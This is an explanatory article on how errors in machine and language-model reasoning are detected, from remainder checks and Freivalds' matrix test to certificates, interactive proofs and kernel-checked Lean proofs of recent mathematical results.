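# Checking a computer's answer: how errors in machine reasoning are found and how disputes over them are settled

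## What a check of the working can and cannot show

Checking a computer's answer means finding out whether it is right without relying on the machine that produced it. The practice is older than computers. A child who doubts that 91 − 37 is 54 can add 54 and 37 to see whether the sum is 91. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on how programs can supply evidence for their own results, starts from this habit. For most of the history of computing, the answers came from programs that people had written line by line. Many now come from language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which reply in ordinary sentences and often show working that looks like a person's. People can examine that working, but how much they can settle by doing so depends on who examines it, how the answer was produced and what kind of mistake it contains.

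The *solver* is the system that produced the disputed answer. The *verifier* judges that answer, and can be a program, another language model or a person. A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject a right one, which is a *false rejection*. It could avoid all false rejections by accepting every answer, or all false acceptances by rejecting every answer, but either way it would be useless. A low rate of one error therefore means little without the rate of the other.

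Computer scientists use stricter terms for verifiers whose errors they can bound by proof. *Soundness* is a guarantee that the verifier never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a small stated probability. *Completeness* is a guarantee that it accepts a true claim when the claim comes with proper support. Both can be quantified when the verifier puts random challenges to a "prover", the party making the claim. The soundness error is at most ε if the verifier accepts any false claim with probability at most ε, whatever strategy the prover uses. The completeness error is at most δ if the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 1 − δ. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which builds tests of this kind for language models, includes six families of task with a soundness error below 2⁻²³, less than one chance in eight million.

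Soundness must hold against "any strategy", so a good track record does not establish it. If a verifier passed only one wrong answer in a hundred on a test set, that measured rate of false acceptance guarantees nothing about the next answer, especially if someone designed that answer to get past the verifier.

The classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption because a person reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model acting as the verifier may also reject good arguments or miss bad ones when it works near the limit of its competence. For both people and language models, usually only measured error rates are available.

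### How a program and a language model arrive at an answer

A conventional program follows fixed rules, so a payroll program given the same input under the same conditions takes the same steps and prints the same figure. That figure can still be wrong. The programmer may have written a wrong rule, and *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* observes that developers rarely verify even banking systems and operating systems formally, that is, prove that they behave as specified in every case. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with an imaginary machine that keeps three significant digits, so it adds 1230 and 23.4 and gets 1250 instead of 1253.4. It will get 1250 every time, so repeating the calculation won't reveal the error.

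A language model produces a sum the same way it produces any other text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes the steps. The system splits the input into *tokens*, which are common word fragments or symbols, and turns each into a list of numbers. The model uses all of these lists to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from the text on which the developers trained the model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature favors the most likely tokens.

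Because the system draws each token at random, the same question can get different answers. The answers often still vary at temperature zero, where the system always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab traced the main cause to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the scores for the next token can then shift slightly between runs. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, a slight shift can change which one the system picks.

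Most current models can also write out intermediate reasoning, known as the *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, researchers found in 2022 that asking a model for its intermediate steps improved its answers in arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained its o1 models to produce long chains of thought in which they try out strategies and catch some of their own mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now let users set how much of this reasoning a model does, which affects how well it does arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 4.5, found that most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right with no written reasoning, but even frontier models can't do five-digit ones without writing out steps. Whether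 the written steps show how the model got its answer is a separate problem.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,000 additions, a hundred for each length from one digit to a hundred, and asked for just the answer. Every model working without a tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew. Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model in effect adds the numbers with one of them shifted into the wrong columns. In a "close carry" error, it carries a one when a column comes to 9, or fails to carry when the column comes to 10. In 47 + 32, for instance, the units add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 79. A model that carries anyway writes 89. Together, the two kinds made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are 2025 models that their makers have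 since replaced.

Some of the errors in adding long numbers come from how the models read and write them. GPT-5 reads long numbers in three-digit chunks, with any leftover digits in a shorter chunk at the end, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Models also write from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The carrying mistakes seemed roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum contains about 15 close carries, so if *p* is 2%, the chance of a right answer is 74%. The chance of a right answer falls in the same way for any long piece of working whose steps fail independently.

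Giving a model a calculator helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run short programs, but it still made errors, sometimes because it did not use the tool and sometimes because it miscopied what the tool returned. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, note that newer models remain fallible, even though language models have produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and deployed models often hand larger calculations to tools. Their experiments used five small models that anyone can download. One of these, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% of nearly 17,000 multiplications right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Errors that small look plausible, and a rough estimate will not catch them.

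### Three kinds of fault

The most obvious kind of fault is an arithmetic error. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, another small model, which had to work out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It correctly wrote 558 for 9 × 62 and 4340 for 70 × 62, but then added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. Anyone can find the mistake by redoing the addition, without knowing why the model was multiplying.

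A bad step of reasoning can survive that kind of check. Suppose a price of 80 dollars rises by 25% and then falls by 25%, and someone argues that it is 80 dollars again because 25 minus 25 is 0. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument relies on an unstated and false assumption that percentages of different amounts can be added. The rise is 25% of 80 dollars, or 20 dollars, which takes the price to 100 dollars. The fall is 25% of 100 dollars, or 25 dollars, which takes it to 75 dollars. For successive changes *a* and *b*, the net change is *a* + *b* + *ab*, and the argument left out the last term. Here *ab* is 0.25 × −0.25, or −6.25%, and 6.25% of 80 dollars is the missing 5 dollars.

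People often make this mistake. Chen and Rao (2007), in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, gave 255 students pairs of successive percentage changes, in things like fuel prices and fund returns, and asked for the overall effect. In all, 59% added the percentages and 26% chose the right answer. In a later experiment the changes were 70% and 45%. Half the students added them when both were increases, but only 18% did when both were decreases, where adding would have meant a price cut of 115%. Adding was equally wrong in both cases, but people noticed the mistake when it gave an absurd answer.

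The remaining fault is a correct answer to the wrong question. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives the simple example of a solver that is asked for a perimeter but computes an area. Every line of the working may be correct, so a verifier who checks the working without comparing it to the question cannot detect the fault.

In research mathematics, as in school problems, a correct answer can be an answer to the wrong question. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 problems from a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, all listed as open. The agent, which included its own verifier, returned 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed, so more than two thirds of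 the graded answers were false acceptances by the verifier. (The team could not have graded output on all 700 problems, so there is no matching figure for false rejections.) The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 50 were valid mathematics about a misread or badly worded problem, often a trivial one. In one case the database had copied Erdős's wording faithfully, but the wording was wrong. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification, in which a program checks every step of a proof, cannot help with misread or badly worded problems.

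How common each fault is varies with the solver and the problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted models' mistakes on mathematics problems into classes and counted 135 errors of arithmetic and algebra, 230 of logic and reasoning, and 185 of understanding the problem. Some solutions fell into more than one class. On those figures, a verifier that only redid the calculations would miss most of the errors. Another class covers supposed errors that were not errors, including answers that turned out to be right.

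### What a fault in the working does to the answer

An answer can be right even when the working contains a fault. In the earlier price example, a solver might write that 80 plus 25% is 100, then take off 25 to get 75. If it has misread "25%" as "25 dollars", the second step is faulty, but the answer is still correct because 25% of 100 is 25. With a starting price of 40, the price would rise to 50 and the same mistake would give 25 instead of 37.50. A verifier that spots the mistake is right to reject the step, but rejecting the answer of 75 would be a false rejection. The fault removes a reason to believe the answer, but showing that an answer is false requires further evidence, such as a correct calculation with a different result.

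Correct working shows only that the answer follows from the problem as the solver interpreted it. The 50 pointless Erdős solutions, for example, were valid only in this sense.

There are six common ways to check an answer. The first is to repeat the work, preferably by another route, such as multiplying 80 by 1.25 and then by 0.75. The second is to test something that would have to be true if the answer or method were right. If equal percentages cancelled, a price that rose by 100% and then fell by 100% would return to where it began, but it falls to zero. Randomized tests of long calculations also work by testing consequences. The third is to inspect a *certificate*, which is extra output that makes the answer easy to check. For example, a sorting program can also list where each item stood in the original, so that a short, trusted program can confirm that the sorted list contains the same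 items. The fourth is to read the argument and check that each step follows from what came before. A person or a language model can do this, as can a proof checker if the argument is in a strict logical language. The fifth is to ask the solver the same question afresh or have it review its own answer, though whatever caused the mistake may cause it again. The sixth is to ask another system, which helps to the extent that it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and Rao's students made the same mistake so often that a vote among them would have chosen the wrong method by more than two to one.

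## Checking a calculation without repeating it

Repeating a calculation costs as much as doing it the first time. For many problems a verifier can do better, because confirming an answer takes much less work than finding it. Suppose a customer sends one payment to cover some of 50 unpaid invoices, without saying which. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to choose among the invoices, about a quadrillion, and a program may have to search through a great many of them. If it returns a list of 23 invoices, a clerk can confirm with 22 additions that they come to the amount paid. (Other sets may come to the same amount, so the additions don't show that the customer meant these 23.)

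Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, meaning that the work of checking grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2021) describes them as problems where the work of finding a solution grows exponentially, but the definition doesn't require this, and some problems in NP are also easy to solve.

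A quick check also makes an unreliable solver useful, because one can retry until an answer passes. A solver that is right one time in ten will need ten attempts on average. But the check must reject nearly all wrong answers. If it passes 1% of them, about 8% of the answers it accepts from that solver will be wrong. If the solver is right only one time in a thousand, 91% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

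### Remainders

Around 950, the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described a check on multiplication that people still learn as "casting out nines". To check that 347 × 286 = 99,242, you add the digits of each number, and keep adding until one digit is left. The digits of 347 add up to 14, which reduces to 5, and the digits of 286 add up to 16, which reduces to 7. You then multiply 5 by 7 to get 35, which reduces to 8. The digits of 99,242 add up to 26, which also reduces to 8, so the answer passes.

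Casting out nines works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The product of two numbers also leaves the same remainder as the product of their remainders. A mismatch therefore proves that something is wrong. For example, Qwen3-8B answered 4858 for 62 × 79, but 4858 leaves a remainder of 7 and the correct product must leave 2.

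A match proves much less, because any wrong answer passes if its error is a multiple of 9. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so 99,422 passes when the right answer is 99,242, an error of 180. Errors aren't spread evenly; if they were, one in nine would get through. Casting out nines catches one of the two mistakes that Bie and colleagues saw most often when language models added long numbers, and misses the other. A single wrong carry changes the total by a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 9, so the test always catches it. The other mistake is misalignment, which can turn 47 + 32 into 47 + 320. Moving a number *b* one column to the left makes it 10*b*, so the error is 9*b*, and the test never catches it.

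A remainder test by 11 catches the swapped digits. It alternately adds and subtracts a number's digits, starting by adding the rightmost. For 286 this gives 6 − 8 + 2 = 0, so any multiple of 286 must also leave a remainder of 0. The right answer gives 2 − 4 + 2 − 9 + 9 = 0, but 99,422 gives 2 − 2 + 4 − 9 + 9 = 4. The test catches every swap of two different neighboring digits, but it misses some other errors. For example, swapping the thousands and tens digits of the right answer gives 94,292, which is off by 4,950, or 50 × 99, and passes both tests.

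The remedy is to pick the divisor at random after the solver has given its answer. A wrong answer passes a test by a prime *p* only if *p* divides the error, and a number of limited size has few large prime factors. Suppose the solver has multiplied two 100-digit numbers. The product has at most 200 digits, so the error in any answer of that length is below 10²⁰⁰. Any 40 six-digit primes multiply to more than 10²⁰⁰, so at most 39 of the 68,906 six-digit primes can divide the error. The chance of drawing one of them is at most about 1 in 1,767, and the chance of doing so in two separate draws is at most about 1 in 3 million. *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* (Dumas and Kaltofen, 2018) uses the same argument to check calculations on large tables of numbers.

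Long multiplication of two 100-digit numbers needs 10,000 products of single digits, while finding the remainders takes one pass over about 400 digits. The bound on the chance of missing an error also holds for every wrong answer, including one designed to deceive the verifier, because it depends on the verifier's random draw, not on a guess about which errors are likely.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

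A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices *A* and *B*, one pairs each row of *A* with each column of *B*, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product with far fewer multiplications.

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a solver returns a matrix *C* with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier flips a coin for each column to get a list *t* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *t*, then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *t*. If *C* really is *AB*, the two must agree. There are only four possible lists here:

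| *t* | *Bt* | *A*(*Bt*) | *Ct* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The list (1, 0) misses the error because it leaves out the second column, where the error is. The list (0, 1) exposes it.

The test catches a wrong product of any size at least half the time. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. Suppose all the coins have been flipped except the one for column *k*. Entry *j* of *Dt* will be some fixed number *s* if the last coin gives 0, and *s* plus the nonzero entry if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one is zero. However the other coins landed, the last flip therefore has at least an even chance of making entry *j* nonzero,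 which exposes the error.

If the coins are flipped again for each test, a false product passes *k* tests with probability at most 1/2 to the power *k*, which is less than one in a million for 20 tests. A true product always passes if the arithmetic is exact, so a single failure proves the product is false. Each test needs about 3*n*² multiplications for *n* × *n* matrices, while the ordinary method of finding the product needs *n*³. This saves nothing in the 2 × 2 example, but 20 tests of a 1,000 × 1,000 product take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

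Instead of flipping coins, the verifier can draw each number in *t* from 101 values, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100. At most one value for column *k* can then hide the error, so the bound on the chance that a single test misses it falls from 1/2 to 1/101.

### Checking a program against itself

Freivalds' test uses only the solver's answer. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of checkers that may also run the suspect program on other inputs. In the definition given by Devadas and Rubinfeld (2015) in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, the checker receives a program *P* and an input *x*. If *P* is right on every input, the checker must pass *P* with probability at least 2/3. If *P* is wrong on *x*, the checker must fail *P* with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the check and taking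 the majority verdict can make both kinds of error as rare as needed. If *P* is right on *x* but wrong on some other input, the definition allows either verdict. A failure therefore shows that the program has a fault somewhere, but the disputed answer may still be right.

Suppose a program that should multiply by 7 gives 406 for 58. The checker can split 58 at random into 23 + 35 and run the program on both parts. It should get 161 and 245, which add up to 406. This tests only whether the answers are consistent with one another. A program that multiplied by 8 would also pass, because it would give 464 for 58, and 184 and 280 for the parts, which add up to 464. To catch this error, the checker needs at least one answer it can easily work out independently, such as 7 × 100 = 700. The program's answers for 23 and 77 should add up to 700, but the faulty program's answers add up to 800.

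Devadas and Rubinfeld do the same in binary, where multiplying by a power of two only shifts the digits. They prove that 96 tests against a known total and about 709 random splits have at least a 3/4 chance of catching any program that is wrong on at least an eighth of its inputs. The number of tests doesn't depend on the length of the inputs.

Random splitting can also correct a wrong answer. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains a method that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised. Suppose a program that finds remainders on division by 7 always gets 1,000 wrong. A corrector can split 1,000 into 377 + 623, whose remainders are 6 and 0, or into 212 + 788, whose remainders are 2 and 4. Both pairs of remainders add up to 6, the right answer. In general, to find *f*(*a*), the corrector draws a random *x*, computes *f*(*x*) + *f*(*a* − *x*), and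 repeats this with new values of *x*. (If *x* is larger than *a*, the difference wraps around the end of the range.) Taken alone, *x* and *a* − *x* are each equally likely to be any number in the range, so it doesn't matter if the program fails on *a* itself.

If the program is right on four fifths of all inputs, its answer for each half of a split is wrong at most a fifth of the time, so the sum is wrong at most two fifths of the time. A majority vote over many splits should therefore give the right answer. With 101 independent splits, the chance that most of the sums are wrong is about 2%. Multiplication requires a more accurate program, because both factors must be split and four smaller products added. Warmbrand's guarantee for multiplication requires the program to be wrong on at most 1 in 16 random inputs, so that all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. A small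 language model like Qwen3.5-2B is far less accurate than that. It got 56.4% of its multiplications right in the tests by Bolton and colleagues.

A check against known values led to the discovery of one of the best-known faults in computer hardware. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was calculating new results about prime numbers, and as a safeguard his program also recalculated known ones, such as how many primes there are up to a given number. In June one of these disagreed with the published figure. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he searched his 3,000 lines of code for the mistake, then found a compiler bug, which he took for a while to be the cause. The real cause was Intel's Pentium processor, which got certain divisions wrong. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, the result was off by about one part in 16,000, so multiplying it by 3,145,727 would have given a number about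 256 too small. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into the hardware to catch such errors throughout a chip's life.

### Certificates

A certifying algorithm makes the verifier's work easier by returning a certificate along with its answer. One example finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 252 and 198 it returns 18, together with the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier confirms that 18 divides both numbers. The equation then rules out any larger common divisor, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18. The verifier doesn't need to know how the program found the 4 and the 5.

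Some problems have a certificate for "yes" and another for "no". Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarreled sit together. If the program finds a seating plan that works, it returns the plan. Otherwise, it returns a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarreled with the next. Three guests who have all quarreled with one another form such a ring, and with only two tables, two of them must sit together.

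Dumas and Kaltofen require that checking a certificate take less computation than any known way of finding the answer, because a customer who buys computing from a cloud service gains nothing if verifying the result takes as much work as producing it. Blum and Kannan's checkers don't have to meet that standard. They can run the program again on altered inputs, so checking sometimes takes longer than the original computation.

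A counterexample is a certificate that a general claim is false, and in July 2026 one settled a famous question in algebra. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn *n* numbers into *n* new numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. From the formulas one can compute a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. If it is never zero, two starting points that are close enough together can't lead to the same result. The conjecture was that in this case no two starting points lead to the same result, however far apart they are. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a rule for three numbers that breaks it, and announced it in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) describes as a very casual post on X. The rule turns *x*, *y* and *z* into:

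- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who can handle fractions can check half of the claim. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term is zero except the first *z*, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first line is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. These two starting points and a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all lead to the same result.

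The other half of the claim is that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* confirms this with a few lines of code in the mathematics program Mathematica. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the example in the proof assistant Isabelle. The entry is dated July 20, the day of the announcement.

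Finding the rule was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification "extremely quick" but thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the example. The determinant could have contained terms up to degree 18, and all of them except the constant had to cancel. Tao counts 1,299 conditions, but his formula gives 1,329, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.

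The short calculation is also stronger evidence than any model's output or expert's opinion about the conjecture. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that the premise was wrong and the problem was still open, and offered to look into the matter if he had a source. The counterexample itself would have been enough, because checking it requires no trust in the person or system that supplies it.

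If the conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof covering every possible rule, because no single set of numbers could have shown it. The case of two numbers was still open when Tao wrote.

### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a single message, but in an interactive proof the verifier can ask the prover questions and choose them at random. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized interactive proofs in the 1980s. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. Some later protocols have two provers argue against each other, but one prover is enough for many problems.

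Dumas and Kaltofen give a protocol for checking the characteristic polynomial of a matrix, a formula that engineers use to study vibrations. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the polynomial is (λ − *a*)(λ − *d*) − *bc*. If the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is λ² − 5λ − 2. For large matrices the polynomial is long and hard to compute, but its value at any one λ is a single determinant, which is easier to certify.

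The prover first commits to a formula for the determinant. Suppose it sends λ² − 5λ + 2, where the last sign should be a minus. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and asks for the determinant's value there, with a certificate. The true value is 9 × 6 − 6 = 48, but the prover's formula gives 52. If the prover answers 48, it contradicts its own formula. If it answers 52, it has to defend a false claim about one determinant, which the verifier can check. This reduces a claim about a whole formula to a claim about one number.

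For an *n* × *n* matrix, a false formula can agree with the true one at no more than *n* values of λ. If *n* is 1,000 and the verifier picks λ at random from ten million numbers, a false formula passes this step with probability at most one in ten thousand. The prover must send the formula before learning λ. A prover who knew in advance that λ would be 10 could send λ² − 6λ + 8, which is wrong but gives 48 at λ = 10, as the true formula does.

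Questioning the prover live isn't always practical, for instance when someone publishes a result for strangers to check. The prover can then derive the "random" challenge from a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of the problem and the committed formula. Any change to the formula changes the challenge unpredictably. This makes soundness depend on the assumption that nobody can predict the hash's output.

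### When the person checking makes mistakes

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate how far a human verifier's mistakes weaken these guarantees. If the person carries out a check properly with probability *c*, and a proper check passes a false claim with probability *q*, then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). This pessimistically assumes that a botched check always passes a false claim. A true claim can also be wrongly rejected, because to pass, it needs the language model to reply adequately and the person to check the reply properly in every round.

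More checks therefore reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections. If the reviewer has a fixed amount of effort to spend, each extra check also leaves less for the others. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc apply this to Freivalds' test on 20 × 20 matrices, with 120 units of effort and whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at 101. They set a limit of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection. Their formulas give these upper bounds:

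| Review | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Four checks | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| Five checks | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| Six checks | 1.7% | 13.4% |
| Multiplying the matrices directly | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Five is the only number of checks that meets both limits. Four are too few to rule out a false product, and six leave too little effort for each check. Direct multiplication would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes, but it takes 15,600 multiplications and additions, compared with 11,700 for the five checks, and under the model's assumptions people get it wrong more often.

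The calculation shows that a longer review by a fallible person isn't always better, but its reliability figures are assumed rather than measured in people. If direct multiplication took half as much of the reviewer's attention as assumed, it would also meet both limits. The need for exactly five checks also depends on using only zeros and ones as test numbers. Drawing them from all 101 values would bring both error bounds for a single check below 2%, provided the larger numbers didn't make the check harder to carry out.

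Random checks are inefficient in another of the paper's examples, where a language model proposes a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not placing a speaker in two rooms at once. If one requirement is broken, a random check has a one in 100 chance of picking it. With a reviewer who carries out 90% of checks properly, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the bound on the chance of accepting a faulty schedule down to 5%, while going through the whole list once would take 100.

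### What these methods need

One wrong entry among the 400 in a 20 × 20 matrix product affects half of all possible tests, because multiplication carries the error into every test whose list includes that entry's column. A clash in a schedule, however, affects only the requirement it breaks. Random checking saves work only when the problem's structure makes a small error show up in many places.

The methods also need exact rules for what counts as agreement. On a computer that rounds its results, *A*(*Bt*) and *Ct* can differ slightly even when the product is as accurate as the machine allows, so a strict comparison can wrongly reject it. Allowing a small difference avoids this but can let small errors pass.

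These checks require, above all, a precisely stated problem. Casting out nines can test whether 347 × 286 is 99,242, but not whether the user should have multiplied those two numbers. When a person asks a language model whether a contract is fair or why a company's sales fell, there is no equation to test at a random point and usually no short certificate. If people can express the question and the reasoning in strict logical language, a formal proof can serve as the certificate, even if the problem lacks the special structure that Freivalds' test depends on.

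## Programs that check proofs

Finding a formal proof may take years or an enormous search, but a program can check it one step at a time. People write formal proofs in a *proof assistant*, which combines a strict logical language with tools for building proofs in it. Proof assistants include Isabelle and Rocq, but most AI systems that write formal proofs use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013 while at Microsoft Research. According to slides from Lean's developers, people have formalized more than 270,000 theorems in it.

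*Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that Lean treats each mathematical statement as a *type*. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text, and a compiler can reject a program that supplies text where a number is required. In Lean, a proof of a statement is a piece of data whose type is that statement, so Lean checks a proof by checking that every part has the type its place requires.

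This proof, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, fits on two lines:

```
theorem swap_parts (r s : Prop) : r ∧ s → s ∧ r :=
  fun ⟨hr, hs⟩ => ⟨hs, hr⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two propositions *r* and *s*, "*r* and *s*" implies "*s* and *r*". The second line is the proof, a function that turns any proof of "*r* and *s*" into a proof of "*s* and *r*". A proof of "*r* and *s*" is a pair of proofs, one of *r* (here called hr) and one of *s* (hs). The function returns the pair in reverse order.

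Lean first translates this into a core language that leaves nothing implicit. The second pair of angle brackets becomes a rule that takes a proof of one proposition and a proof of another and returns a proof of both. The translated proof then goes to the *kernel*, the small program that decides whether a formal proof is valid. The kernel works out the type of each part. To build a proof of "*s* and *r*", the rule needs a proof of *s* and then a proof of *r*, and hs and hr have those types. The whole function therefore has the type on the first line, and the kernel accepts it. If the author had forgotten to swap the pair, there would be a proof of *r* where the rule needs a proof of *s*, and Lean would reject the proof. The check doesn't depend on what *r* and *s* are about.

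Few people write long proofs at this level. Most use *tactics*, commands that build pieces of the proof automatically. One tactic, grind, can prove the swap theorem by itself. Tactics are complicated and have bugs, but users don't need to trust them, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof even if faulty automation produced it (*Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, 2026). The same applies to proofs from a language model, so even a model that is rarely right can be useful.

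Lean's kernel accepts three standard axioms without proof. Roughly, they are that equivalent statements are interchangeable, that one can choose an item from any collection known not to be empty, and that when one groups items by a relation, related items belong to the same group. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean treats this as an extra axiom, so a list of the axioms behind a theorem should show that a proof is missing. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that Lean's command for listing axioms can miss some of them, and describes a separate script that traces them all.

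If the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true. The proof may only lack a step that a mathematician would consider obvious, because formal proofs need far more detail than people normally write.

### From the Kepler conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. After years of work, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it, because they could not check all the computer work. Hales then set out to produce a formal proof, which he and a large team finished in 2014.

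The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was formal from the start. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian counterexample in July, announced a proof he had found with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he gave no traditional proof because a printed one would be far too long for anyone to check. Instead, he released about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

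Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the first day of checking. Alpöge's library proves five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and a similar statement about a wider family of functions. By that evening Sutherland had these results:

| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code has errors | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
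| The proof assumes something extra | List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Lean skipped a check while compiling | Run the official kernel again on every file | Accepted all of them |
| The official kernel has a bug | Run nanoda, a separate kernel written in the language Rust | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| The official kernel has a bug | Run con-leche, another separate kernel | Accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes |
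| The official kernel has a bug | Run lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, on each file | Accepted all of them, five only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| The theorems are not the intended ones | Compare them with a separate file of statements | All five match |

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. This doesn't weaken the results, because the checks are ordinary programs that don't depend on Claude's judgment, and Sutherland published the files and commands so that others could run them. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reported that dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in it.

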